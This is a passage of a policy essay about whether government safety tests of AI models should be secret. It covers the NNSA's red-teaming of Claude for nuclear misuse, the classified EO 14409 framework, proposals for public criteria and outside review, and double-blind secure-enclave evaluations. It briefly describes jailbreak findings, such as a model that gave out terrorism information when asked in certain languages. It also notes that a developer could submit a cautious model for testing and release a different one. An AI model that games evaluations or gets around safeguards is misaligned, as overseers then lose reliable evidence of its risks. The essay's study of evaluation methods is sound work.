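The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has done this with Anthropic. In April 2024, the two began working together to test whether Claude, Anthropic's family of models, could help spread nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming the models in a secure environment, playing the part of people trying to misuse them. The partners were also looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

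The NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the signs with Anthropic's team. Anthropic used them to build a classifier that screens conversations as they happen.

The classifier was also hard to check, because the NNSA could not share its classified knowledge and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the labels were right. The partners repeated the process to improve the classifier's precision.

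In results Anthropic announced in August 2025, the classifier labelled 96.2 per cent of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic took this to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

The test was too small to support that claim. It used a little over 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The three percentages are consistent only if nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, which leaves roughly 80 harmless ones. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate as high as almost 4 per cent, at the usual level of statistical confidence. Even a 1 per cent rate matters because dangerous conversations are rare. If 100,000 people ask harmless questions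 about nuclear subjects and ten ask dangerous ones, that rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten correct ones.

The classifier raised false alarms after Anthropic began using it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which reviews flagged conversations in groups, classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's own red team, who were sending deliberately suspicious prompts and did not know it was running. Anthropic reported that the classifier performed well on real traffic but published no error rates for that traffic.

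Anthropic's announcement also leaves out the list of warning signs, the share of traffic that the classifier screens, and everything the NNSA learned in its year of red-teaming. Readers don't find out whether any version of Claude could have given a weapons builder significant help. There is good reason to withhold the list, because someone who had read it could word a question to avoid detection. The reason for withholding even a general finding is weaker. A weapons builder would learn very little from a sentence such as "the models gave no significant help", though the opposite finding might lead one to use Claude.

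The project is still good evidence for closed work, because people who knew how to recognize a dangerous question contributed that knowledge to a commercial product without publishing it. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The project is weaker evidence that cleared testers need to keep all their work secret, since Anthropic published the method, the test results and some of the failures without revealing how to build a weapon.

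### Time to prepare

Another argument for secrecy is that it gives the government time to act on a finding before attackers learn of it. Suppose testers find that an unreleased model can break into a common make of network router. Officials could alert the manufacturer, protect federal systems and let utilities use the model to search their own networks before attackers knew to look for a flaw. If officials announced the finding at once, attackers and defenders would start work on the same day, even if the announcement left out the method.

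EO 14409 was drafted with this kind of preparation in mind. An earlier, unsigned draft that Gizmodo published directed officials to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems and expand programmes that improve AI-enabled defensive tools. It also provided for the vulnerability clearinghouse that became GOLD EAGLE.

A columnist at Semafor went further and argued that the real use of the review is to give the government a head start. He wrote that private companies know more than the government about AI safety, and that nobody can certify a model as safe. But officials who know what is coming can improve the country's defences and its own offensive hacking, he argued, and they would want to keep that knowledge private anyway. He conceded that secret tests do not inspire confidence and that regulators do not approve drugs or cars this way.

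Offence and defence can conflict. An agency that wants to use a flaw against a foreign government has a reason to delay getting it fixed, and the public can't see whether it has done so.

The head start also lasts only as long as the model under review stays ahead of its rivals. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). If a rival releases a model with the same ability a month later, attackers will have that ability regardless of what the NSA kept secret. The argument therefore supports a delay of weeks or months, and it weakens as comparable models spread.

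### The White House's reasons

None of this directly explains why the White House withheld the framework. It did not respond when reporters asked for its reasons in August, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. On 1 September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four parts of the executive branch for information about the framework, the companies taking part and the legal authority behind it, according to the group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Officials stated their grounds for withholding the framework at the end of October.

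The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out the grounds for withholding them, based on the letter and the accompanying index of records.

| Records | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|
| The framework, seven pages, dated 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privilege for internal government communications |
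| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, 46 pages | National security; the same 2015 law; confidential commercial information |
| A draft of an executive order on AI security, seven pages, dated 24 May | Privilege for internal government communications |

The government said it withheld the partners' names because they came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. Companies also have an ordinary commercial interest in keeping their customers private, and a list of organisations that hold an unreleased model would show a thief where to look for it.

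The government identified the draft order as the record covering its legal authority. It claimed only privilege for the draft, which includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch. The usual argument for such privilege, which is unrelated to hacking or weapons, is that officials give franker advice when they don't expect it to be published.

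The national security claim over the framework is puzzling. Under the public records law, the national security exemption protects only properly classified information. Yet in August a White House official described the framework as unclassified, and the next day officials reviewed it with staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini. If the text was classified, officials should have shown it only to people with clearances. Perhaps the companies saw an unclassified version, or officials classified the text later.

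In the letter, the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This wording does not match the standard for any of the three classification levels. The government also claimed that it could not separate any passage for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on either claim in the documents it reviewed.

### Secret details and secret rules

Most of the case for closed testing supports secrecy about details. The government could withhold test questions, answer keys, elicitation methods, unfixed flaws and intelligence sources, and still publish who runs a review, what kinds of ability it covers, how long it may last and what a developer agrees to by taking part. The argument from trust justifies protecting the developer's model and trade secrets, but the standard terms of an agreement need not reveal either. The head-start argument justifies withholding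 a particular finding for a limited time.

It is harder to decide whether the threshold should be classified, because it is both a rule for developers and part of the test. Export controls offer a precedent for separating these functions. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government has for decades published technical limits, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. A hacking score is easier to manipulate than the length of a key, so the precedent supports publishing some trigger for review but doesn't show that the exact score should be public.

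Two of the arguments could justify secrecy about the rules themselves. A developer who knows exactly what brings a model under review can avoid review, for instance by releasing the model in a form that the rules exclude. A rule can also reveal a finding. If the framework singled out an unusual kind of attack, readers might guess that a model had already carried it out. Either argument could justify removing a paragraph or a number. To justify withholding all seven pages, the government would have to show that the ordinary terms on confidentiality and storage are also dangerous to publish, or that nobody could separate them from the dangerous passages.

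## The argument for public criteria and outside review

Critics of closed testing object to it on scientific, security and democratic grounds, and evidence for one objection lends little support to the others. For example, a secret test could be perfectly accurate and still leave the public with no say over which models are released. A government could also publish every rule of a test that measured nothing useful.

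### Results that nobody else can check

Scientists trust a result more once other people have tried to repeat it or find faults in it, mainly because other people make different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 hacking tests contain a serious fault and that an agency's own reviewers catch half of them. A second group that caught half of the remaining ten would leave five. But if both groups trained at the same agency and share its assumptions about how attackers work, the second may catch almost none of the ten. Outside reviewers can therefore be useful without being more skilled than the agency's staff, as long as they tend to miss different faults.

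Outside reviewers need more than a score. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a paper on testing AI agents (systems that carry out many steps without prompting), gave an example in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Older methods checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight, so it could make a huge mistake along the way and still pass, and nobody would notice without reading every step. In a hacking test, a record of the steps would show whether the model broke into the target or found a password that the testers had accidentally left in a file. But if the model did break in, the record would also show an attacker how to do it.

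Some unpublished criticism carries no such danger. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia, in an exercise that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, ran with the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. They also tested NIST's own guide to AI risks and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful. NIST never published its report on the exercise, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

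NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the account of the motive comes only from unnamed sources. Some of the 139 methods might have helped attackers. For instance, one of Meta's models would share information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian or Gujarati. But the complaint about vague categories would not have helped attackers, and most people who used the guide never got to read that complaint.

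Defenders of secrecy can reply that secret work has reviewers too. Cleared teams at different agencies can repeat one another's tests, and several agencies reportedly share the review under the White House framework. Publishing a test also wouldn't let most outsiders repeat it, because they would need a version of the model with reduced safeguards, which developers lend to very few people. Most outsiders could only criticise the method, which is less useful than repeating the test but can still expose a bad scoring rule.

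Another defence of secrecy is that there is little to review yet. The columnist in Semafor's *View* who saw the framework as a way to give the government a head start compared AI to the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and research to become safe. He thought the government was not hiding the ball because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". If he is right, secrecy conceals less than critics fear. But testers who are still working out their methods have the most to gain from outside criticism, and aviation became safe partly because investigators published what they learned from crashes.

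### Kerckhoffs's principle

The security objection to secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for military ciphers, including that an enemy should be able to steal the system without causing trouble. Only the key, a short secret shared by the sender and the receiver, has to stay hidden. An army can change a lost key the same day, but if its messages are safe only because nobody knows how the cipher works, it has to replace the cipher everywhere once a manual is captured. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated the principle as "the enemy knows the system being used".

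Security researchers call the opposite practice "security by obscurity". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, concede that it has some value, because attackers must first work out how a hidden system operates, but they object to relying on it. Attackers can still find a hidden flaw, and hiding the system keeps away people who would have reported it. They point to NIST's competitions to choose new ciphers, in which every entrant must publish a full description of its cipher and researchers everywhere try to break it before it is widely used. They also cite security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people actually study it and its developers fix the faults promptly.

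Their longest example concerns data that organisations had stripped of names. Companies including Netflix and AOL released such records about their users, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Some researchers had doubts, but organisations took the risk seriously only after others showed that they could put names back on the records. Public scrutiny corrected the mistaken belief that these releases were safe, but it could not make the records private again, so the episode also supports the case for caution about publishing.

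Hall and colleagues recommend that AI developers say what their systems do not protect against and let outsiders look for flaws. They favour having whoever finds a flaw tell the developer first and the public later. They note that many companies' terms of service forbid or discourage such research. They write about openness about AI systems in general, so using their argument against classified government tests extends it. Kerckhoffs's principle, applied to a hacking test, would require the test to keep working even if developers knew how it was built and scored and only the specific questions were secret.

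The analogy with computer security fails when a weakness can't be repaired. People can switch to another cipher when researchers break one, but they can't patch the human body when testers discover that a model can help someone make a pathogen. If the model is open, nobody can recall the copies either. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that this makes AI more like biosecurity than computer security, and therefore more of a government responsibility. They also found no equivalent in computer security for the fear that spreading AI tools could threaten human survival.

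Publishing the details of a test could also make it worse, because under Goodhart's law a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this problem in security research, where a sound cipher works just as well after publication. They still think openness about metrics has important benefits, because nobody can fully understand a system without knowing what its makers were measuring.

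Defenders of closed testing can accept Kerckhoffs's principle and still keep a great deal secret. Under the principle, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, but an army can keep its messages secret. A recipe for a weapon is more like a message than a cipher, since criticism does not make it safer to release. The principle therefore supports publishing the design of a test more than publishing the dangerous abilities the test finds.

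### Rules the public cannot read

The democratic objection would stand even if every secret test were accurate. People can't object to a bad rule about which products they may buy, or notice unequal treatment under it, unless they know what the rule is.

*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) applies this argument to EO 14409. Merve Hickok, who heads the non-profit Center for AI and Digital Policy, accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that smaller companies, academics and journalists cannot learn what the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

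Hickok compares this with drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies publish at least some of their criteria, invite comments or keep records that courts and experts can later examine. The Associated Press makes a similar comparison with the federal highway safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. These agencies also handle trade secrets, so commercial confidentiality alone does not require secret rules. However, they do not face the risk that a foreign adversary will use published criteria to train a product to cheat on their tests.

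Europe offers a closer comparison. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that the EU's AI Office can also demand access to models and evaluate them, but under powers set out in a published law. RUSI objects to making access depend on a classified threshold that outsiders cannot see, not to governments examining models. A drawback of the European approach is that developers are reluctant to open their models to an office that also regulates them.

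Even companies that had heard about the White House framework struggled to say what it covered. In September one source told Axios that the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling industry "you know what I mean".

Complaints have come from both parties and from outside them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bipartisan bill on frontier models, as saying AI governance belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". On the right, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor had. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that decisions of "immense public consequence" should be explained in public.

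The administration's supporters reply that the order does not determine what reaches the public, because companies may decline to take part. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, calls the terms for lending models purely voluntary and describes the order as largely an extension of tests that the leading developers had already accepted. Sean Cairncross said in September that the administration wanted to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime" applied uniformly across the industry, according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*.

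If the scheme really is voluntary, the comparison with drug approval is weak, because a drug company cannot skip the review. But after the Fable 5 shutdown, companies may not feel free to refuse. The more they feel they must take part, the more the framework works like a product rule and the stronger the case for publishing it. Cairncross's preference for flexibility doesn't answer this objection, because the critics worry that flexibility lets officials treat companies differently.

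### Favouritism and retaliation

Secret criteria would make it easier for officials to reward friends and punish enemies. The Center for American Progress imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and giving it, but not the Democratic National Committee, early access to the best models. In another example, a president holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. The Center also suggests that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics as a condition of release.

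The institute presents these as possibilities and offers no evidence that any has happened. Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer in Protect Democracy's lawsuit, also described a risk when she called the secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

The evidence that the administration has punished an AI developer is stronger. In February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge concluded that the designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The administration was still litigating the designation in August. Hickok notes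 that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, boasted on social media that he had thrown the company out "forever".

This history makes it reasonable to ask whether the June order against Fable 5 was also retaliation. The Brennan Center reports that people raised the question and that allies of the administration denied the order was retaliatory. No public evidence settles the matter. Amazon's warning gave officials a reason to act that was unrelated to the Pentagon dispute, and they lifted the controls within three weeks. With published criteria, an honest administration could have shown which rule it was applying and that it would have applied the same rule to any company.

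Evidence of favouritism is thinner. The Brennan Center reports that some AI developers made sizable donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation, but it does not show that any of them received a better review in return. It also cites media reports that David Sacks helped persuade Trump to delay EO 14409 and dropped his opposition after officials cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30. This is evidence that a well-connected investor influenced the rules, but not that he was helping a particular company.

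Large companies saw the framework earlier than others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The reason may have been innocent, since the framework reportedly excluded open models. Early access to models also matters commercially. About 100 organisations had it by August, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. RUSI suggests that being named a trusted partner may itself be worth money to a company. Nobody has yet measured how much business, if any, the excluded firms lost.

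Publishing the rules would not prevent abuse, as defenders of secrecy can fairly point out. The Pentagon punished Anthropic openly, under a known label. But because the designation was public, the company could contest it and a judge could rule on it. A company that lost its place on a secret list might never know it had anything to contest.

### What a security frame leaves out

Secrecy tends to accompany a focus on national security, and critics argue that this focus also narrows the harms officials look for. RUSI uses the term "securitisation" for presenting an issue as a threat so urgent that a small group must handle it outside ordinary politics. Toh told the Associated Press that treating model safety this way overshadows risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Hickok writes that EO 14409 gives the government early access to models trained on enormous amounts of data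 about ordinary people but does not mention privacy or civil liberties.

A model can do serious harm without being good at hacking. The Associated Press mentions an AI agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. A model that did this regularly could put innocent people under suspicion and still score far below any threshold for cyber capability.

The shift towards security began before the present secrecy. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes a public workshop on setting up the AI Safety Institute, held in November 2023 under the Biden administration. Officials had proposed a working group on "Society and Technology". Serena Oduro, of the research institute Data & Society, asked them to consider bias and discrimination in every group. They did not take up her request, and the proposed group became one on "Safety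 & Security". Oduro was at the workshop to argue for one side, so her account is partisan. If it is accurate, officials narrowed their concerns in public, and ending secrecy would not by itself widen them again.

When Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in 2025, he promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards" but complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the centre's main duties appeared largely unchanged, so the new name alone is weak evidence that the government had stopped looking at other harms.

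Supporters of the order say it was meant to deal with a particular danger. Jenny Marron, head of the policy institute IAPS, described it as a step towards the institutions the country needs to detect, respond to and recover from AI crises. The NSA would also be an odd choice to judge whether a model discriminates against loan applicants. This defense is sound if another agency has enough staff to do that job and publishes its findings. CAISI could have done some of that work, but it was small and had orders not to publish.

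## The argument for publishing the rules and protecting only the details

A government can publish the rules of a review while keeping the test secret. Two American policy institutes drew up such plans in 2026. Engineers also tried a technique that lets a tester and a developer keep their secrets from each other.

### Public criteria for restricting a model

The Atlantic Council made its proposal in July, soon after Fable 5 returned to the market. It accepts that some technical details of the NSA's benchmark may have to stay classified, but argues that companies can't plan around a secret standard. Under the proposal, the Commerce Department would publish its criteria for restricting a model already on sale. Congress would then write them into law, because a later administration could easily undo an executive measure.

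The published criteria would cover at least the capabilities that trigger a review, the line between a bug the company can patch and a national security emergency, the notice a company gets before an order takes effect, and the way to appeal an order or have it narrowed.

In an emergency, officials could order a company to suspend public access to a model, but they would first have to write a finding of broad, ongoing harm. They would send the finding to the House and Senate commerce and intelligence committees within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The Council borrowed this idea from laws on sanctions and foreign investment, which already require written findings and notices to Congress.

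The Council would also separate the people who judge a model from the people who restrict it. CAISI would carry out safety reviews, the Bureau of Industry and Security could act only on a written finding from CAISI, and CISA would supply information about threats. The Council acknowledges that under this arrangement companies may disclose less to CAISI, because what they disclose can lead to a ban. It therefore wants review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer.

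The Council prefers CAISI because it expects a standards body to be more open than an intelligence agency, but by July CAISI had been instructed not to publish. A law that gave CAISI the lead would also need to protect its right to publish.

### The Fable 5 order under these rules

Under the Council's rules, Commerce officials would have begun on Friday 12 June by comparing Amazon's report with the published criteria. Anthropic would have had the same criteria and could have argued that the bypass was a bug it could patch, or that rival models could already do what Amazon had shown. Officials would have had to cite a criterion in reply. Instead, Anthropic had to guess what the government was worried about.

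Officials would next have needed a written finding from CAISI. If Anthropic's account is accurate, CAISI's researchers thought the original safeguards were extremely strong, so the centre might have refused to write one. It might also have needed more than a day to examine Amazon's method, and the government would have had to wait.

The finding would have been hard to write because nobody has publicly shown that attackers used the bypass. Officials who read "broad, ongoing harm" strictly could not have issued the order. That strict reading would protect companies from overreaction, but it would also stop the government from acting on a warning. If officials learned that a model could shut down hospital networks, they would have to wait until somebody used it that way. A standard that included imminent harm would solve this problem, though it would leave more to officials' predictions.

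The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on the Friday, so the four congressional committees would have had the finding by early Sunday evening. They could have questioned officials while both models were still offline.

The 30-day limit would have made less difference, because Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, before the order would have expired on 12 July. The Atlantic Council argues that an expiry date would have kept the order from becoming an open-ended bargaining chip. Anthropic might have conceded less if it had known when the order would end, but it was losing customers every day and might have accepted the same terms anyway.

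The order's wording also exposes a gap in the proposal. Because Lutnick barred only foreign nationals from access, a government lawyer could argue that nobody had ordered the company to suspend public access. Mythos 5 was open to a restricted group of customers, so it might not count as a widely used product either. A statute would have to cover any order that effectively takes a model away from the public.

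The Council argues that if Fable 5 had still been restricted under its rules, the restriction would have been open to review. It doesn't claim that the rules would have kept Fable 5 online.

### A public summary with a classified annex

On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its plans in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wanted to know how officials would decide that a model was a national security risk, which agencies would decide, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal or fix a problem. Officials could explain all of this without disclosing any test questions. The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses and foreign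 governments towards Chinese ones.

The evaluation of Alder's invented model shows how such a division might work. The public summary could give the version tested, the dates, the broad types of task, the fact that the model had hacking software and ten attempts at each task, and the name of the official who made the decision. The annex would hold the 15 replicas of real control systems, the exact prompting method and the list of systems the model entered.

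It is harder to say whether the score of 22 out of 40 should be published or protected. Officials could release separate totals for puzzles and replicas without naming any control system, but they would have to decide whether even those totals were too dangerous to release.

Publishing a summary need not take long. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that the British institute AISI published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos within a week and warned that the model could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure.

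Officials who are allowed to publish a summary can still choose not to, unless a law requires one. Illinois has passed a law that requires summaries of company audits. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), from January 2028 frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits and publish summaries of them. The law does not cover the federal government's own tests.

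### Outside checks on the NSA's benchmark

A second proposal, published in October, would leave the benchmark classified and have outside experts check it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that EO 14409 lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it.

Suppose the director sets the threshold at 20 tasks and a model from a favoured company solves 21. A director who also applies the threshold can raise it to 22 without explaining the change to anyone outside the office. If a different office applied it, the director would have to tell that office about the change. Honest errors are also easier to miss when one official does both jobs, because an official who chose a poor test will probably judge its results by the same ideas that made the test look sensible.

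The order's wording leaves some doubt about how far the two powers overlap. IAPS reads it as requiring officials to consult other agencies on the threshold before the NSA director applies it, which gives those agencies a chance to spot a mistake. But they can only advise, so the objection still applies. The Federation goes too far when it writes that no party has the expertise to catch errors, since some of the agencies the director must consult have technical staff, though all of them are part of the government.

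The Federation would remedy this by bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which the government pays for but universities, other non-profits or companies run. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 of them, sponsored by 12 agencies. The Federation suggests MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, all of which have worked on AI and cybersecurity.

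The Pentagon would name some of these centres as assessors, and cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this with FedRAMP, the programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services before federal agencies use them. The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers and have nothing to gain from a particular result. They already have secure buildings and technical staff.

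An extra assessor takes time, but the Federation considers this manageable. A centre can check the benchmark before a model arrives, so that step need not cause any delay. The test and the check of each model's result would both have to fit into the government's 30 days of early access.

The other half of the proposal deals with trusted partners. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would publish criteria based on function, presumably meaning what an organisation does. A rural water utility could then see whether it qualified for early access. The criteria would also rule out the imagined favour to one political party's national committee, because party committees don't run infrastructure. But if the list of partners stayed secret, officials could ignore the criteria and outsiders might not find out.

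### How a secure enclave protects two secrets

Both proposals deal with what the government tells outsiders. Evaluators and AI companies also have secrets to protect from each other. An evaluator who sends questions through a company's servers reveals the test to the company, which could then train its next model on the questions. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, call this "teaching to the test". If the company instead gives the evaluator the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, a thief could steal them and run the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need protection and that existing methods do especially little for evaluators.

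Companies rarely agree to hand over weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that a benchmark could stay secret. They also cite an earlier study as evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models, although MINT Research notes that the study's abstract mentions only "substantial instances" and gives no fraction.

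A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot read. When the enclave starts, its chip creates a key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The key never leaves the hardware, and the chip destroys it when the enclave stops. A technician at the cloud company who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.

Even with encryption, a dishonest operator could load a program into the enclave that copies the test questions and sends them to the developer. Remote attestation lets a user check what software the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the software. The chip signs the list of hashes with a secret key that depends on numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone confirm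 the signature came from a real chip.

The user then compares the hashes with the expected values before sending any data. For the comparison to mean much, the software should be open for inspection, and anyone who builds it from the published source code should get the same hashes. Otherwise the user knows that the enclave is running some fixed program but can't tell what the program does.

Trask and colleagues explain the next step with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that reads both balances, reports who has more and deletes everything. Each sends in a balance only after checking that the enclave is running that program. In an AI evaluation, the developer sends in a model and the tester sends in questions.

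The scheme still requires some trust. A cloud company and a chip manufacturer could defeat it by working together, and so could anyone who extracted the chip's secret numbers. Researchers have broken into earlier enclaves by measuring side effects of the computation or by causing hardware faults.

### The 2024 trial

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working with private data, tried the method in 2024 with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. They used stand-ins for the secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of one of its own models. UK AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of confidential data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the order of work:

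1. Anthropic and UK AISI each put their material on their own server, along with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions and submitted it with rules for how the code could use the real material and who would see the results.
3. Both organisations read the code, had the chance to check the enclave's attestation for themselves, and signed their approval.
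4. Their servers sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted channels, and the enclave ran the code.
5. The enclave sent the results to the researcher, erased what remained and shut down.

Anthropic could read the code that put the questions to the model, but not the questions themselves. But the researcher could see how the model was built, which a developer would want to hide if the model were really secret.

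The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent nearly all the rest preparing and approving the work. The test used five rows of questions and a tiny model, so its computing time is a poor guide to how long a real evaluation would take. The trial did show that a government body and a company could agree on a computation and have a machine enforce the agreement.

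CAISI adopted the same approach in March 2026, when it signed a research agreement with OpenMined. The work was to cover evaluations whose data, models or benchmarks had to stay confidential, including for national security reasons, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

### The Gemini test

In August 2026 Trask and colleagues reported the first evaluation of this kind with real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The questions came from AILuminate, a set of safety tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and from a reserve that no model had processed. The questions tried to draw out harmful answers on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the evaluation and graded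 the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another evaluation with its own private questions.

The steps were much the same as in 2024, with one important addition. A company may not want to show an evaluator the code that runs its model, but an evaluator who approves hidden code can't rule out that it copies the questions. Even secret code consists of small, ordinary operations, such as adding two lists of numbers, so the engineers let the company black out parts of its code while a program confirms that those parts use only operations from an approved list. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so the evaluator can approve the code without reading all of it.

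Google did not fully manage this. Rewriting the software around Flash-Lite to use only public components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect some of the code or check it against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), promises that the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and that Google cannot see the questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's answers either.

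The second promise depends partly on trusting Google. An enclave is meant to protect users from the computer's owner, but here Google owned both the computer and the model. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could not reproduce the hashes for part of the enclave's software because each build used private signing keys. The pilot probably protected well against accidents, such as test questions ending up in a log that Google later used for training, but it gave less protection against deliberate cheating by the company.

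The computing overhead should be small. Trask and colleagues put it below 5 per cent, though this figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 account of its chips rather than a measurement in the pilot. *TRUCE*, a private benchmarking system described in 2024, also had negligible overhead on this kind of hardware. Most of the expense comes from legal agreements and code review, which people still have to handle for each evaluation.

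Size is a more serious limit. The pilot ran on one NVIDIA H100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in a family Google had released the year before. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes, or 13 such processors, just to be loaded. Trask and colleagues plan to link many enclaves through encrypted connections. But the timing of messages between processors can reveal something about a model, and in 2024 OpenMined listed this as an unsolved problem.

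A hacking test would also be harder to run than a set of questions. The model needs computers to attack, so testers would have to put the targets inside the enclave or open a controlled channel to them. Isaac and colleagues say the method will matter most for cybersecurity and government evaluations, but the pilot did not include a test of that kind. It also did not establish whether American officials would allow classified questions on a commercial cloud, however well the chip encrypted them.

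### What attestation can prove

When every check works, attestation proves that the agreed code ran on the model and questions the parties loaded. A tester can't secretly add a step that copies the weights, and a developer can't send back made-up results. This helps two organisations that distrust each other, and a third that trusts the hardware could also check the record.

The test doesn't prove that the company sells the same model it submitted. A developer could submit a cautious version and release a different one. Beers and Toner say future systems might include a way to catch such a switch.

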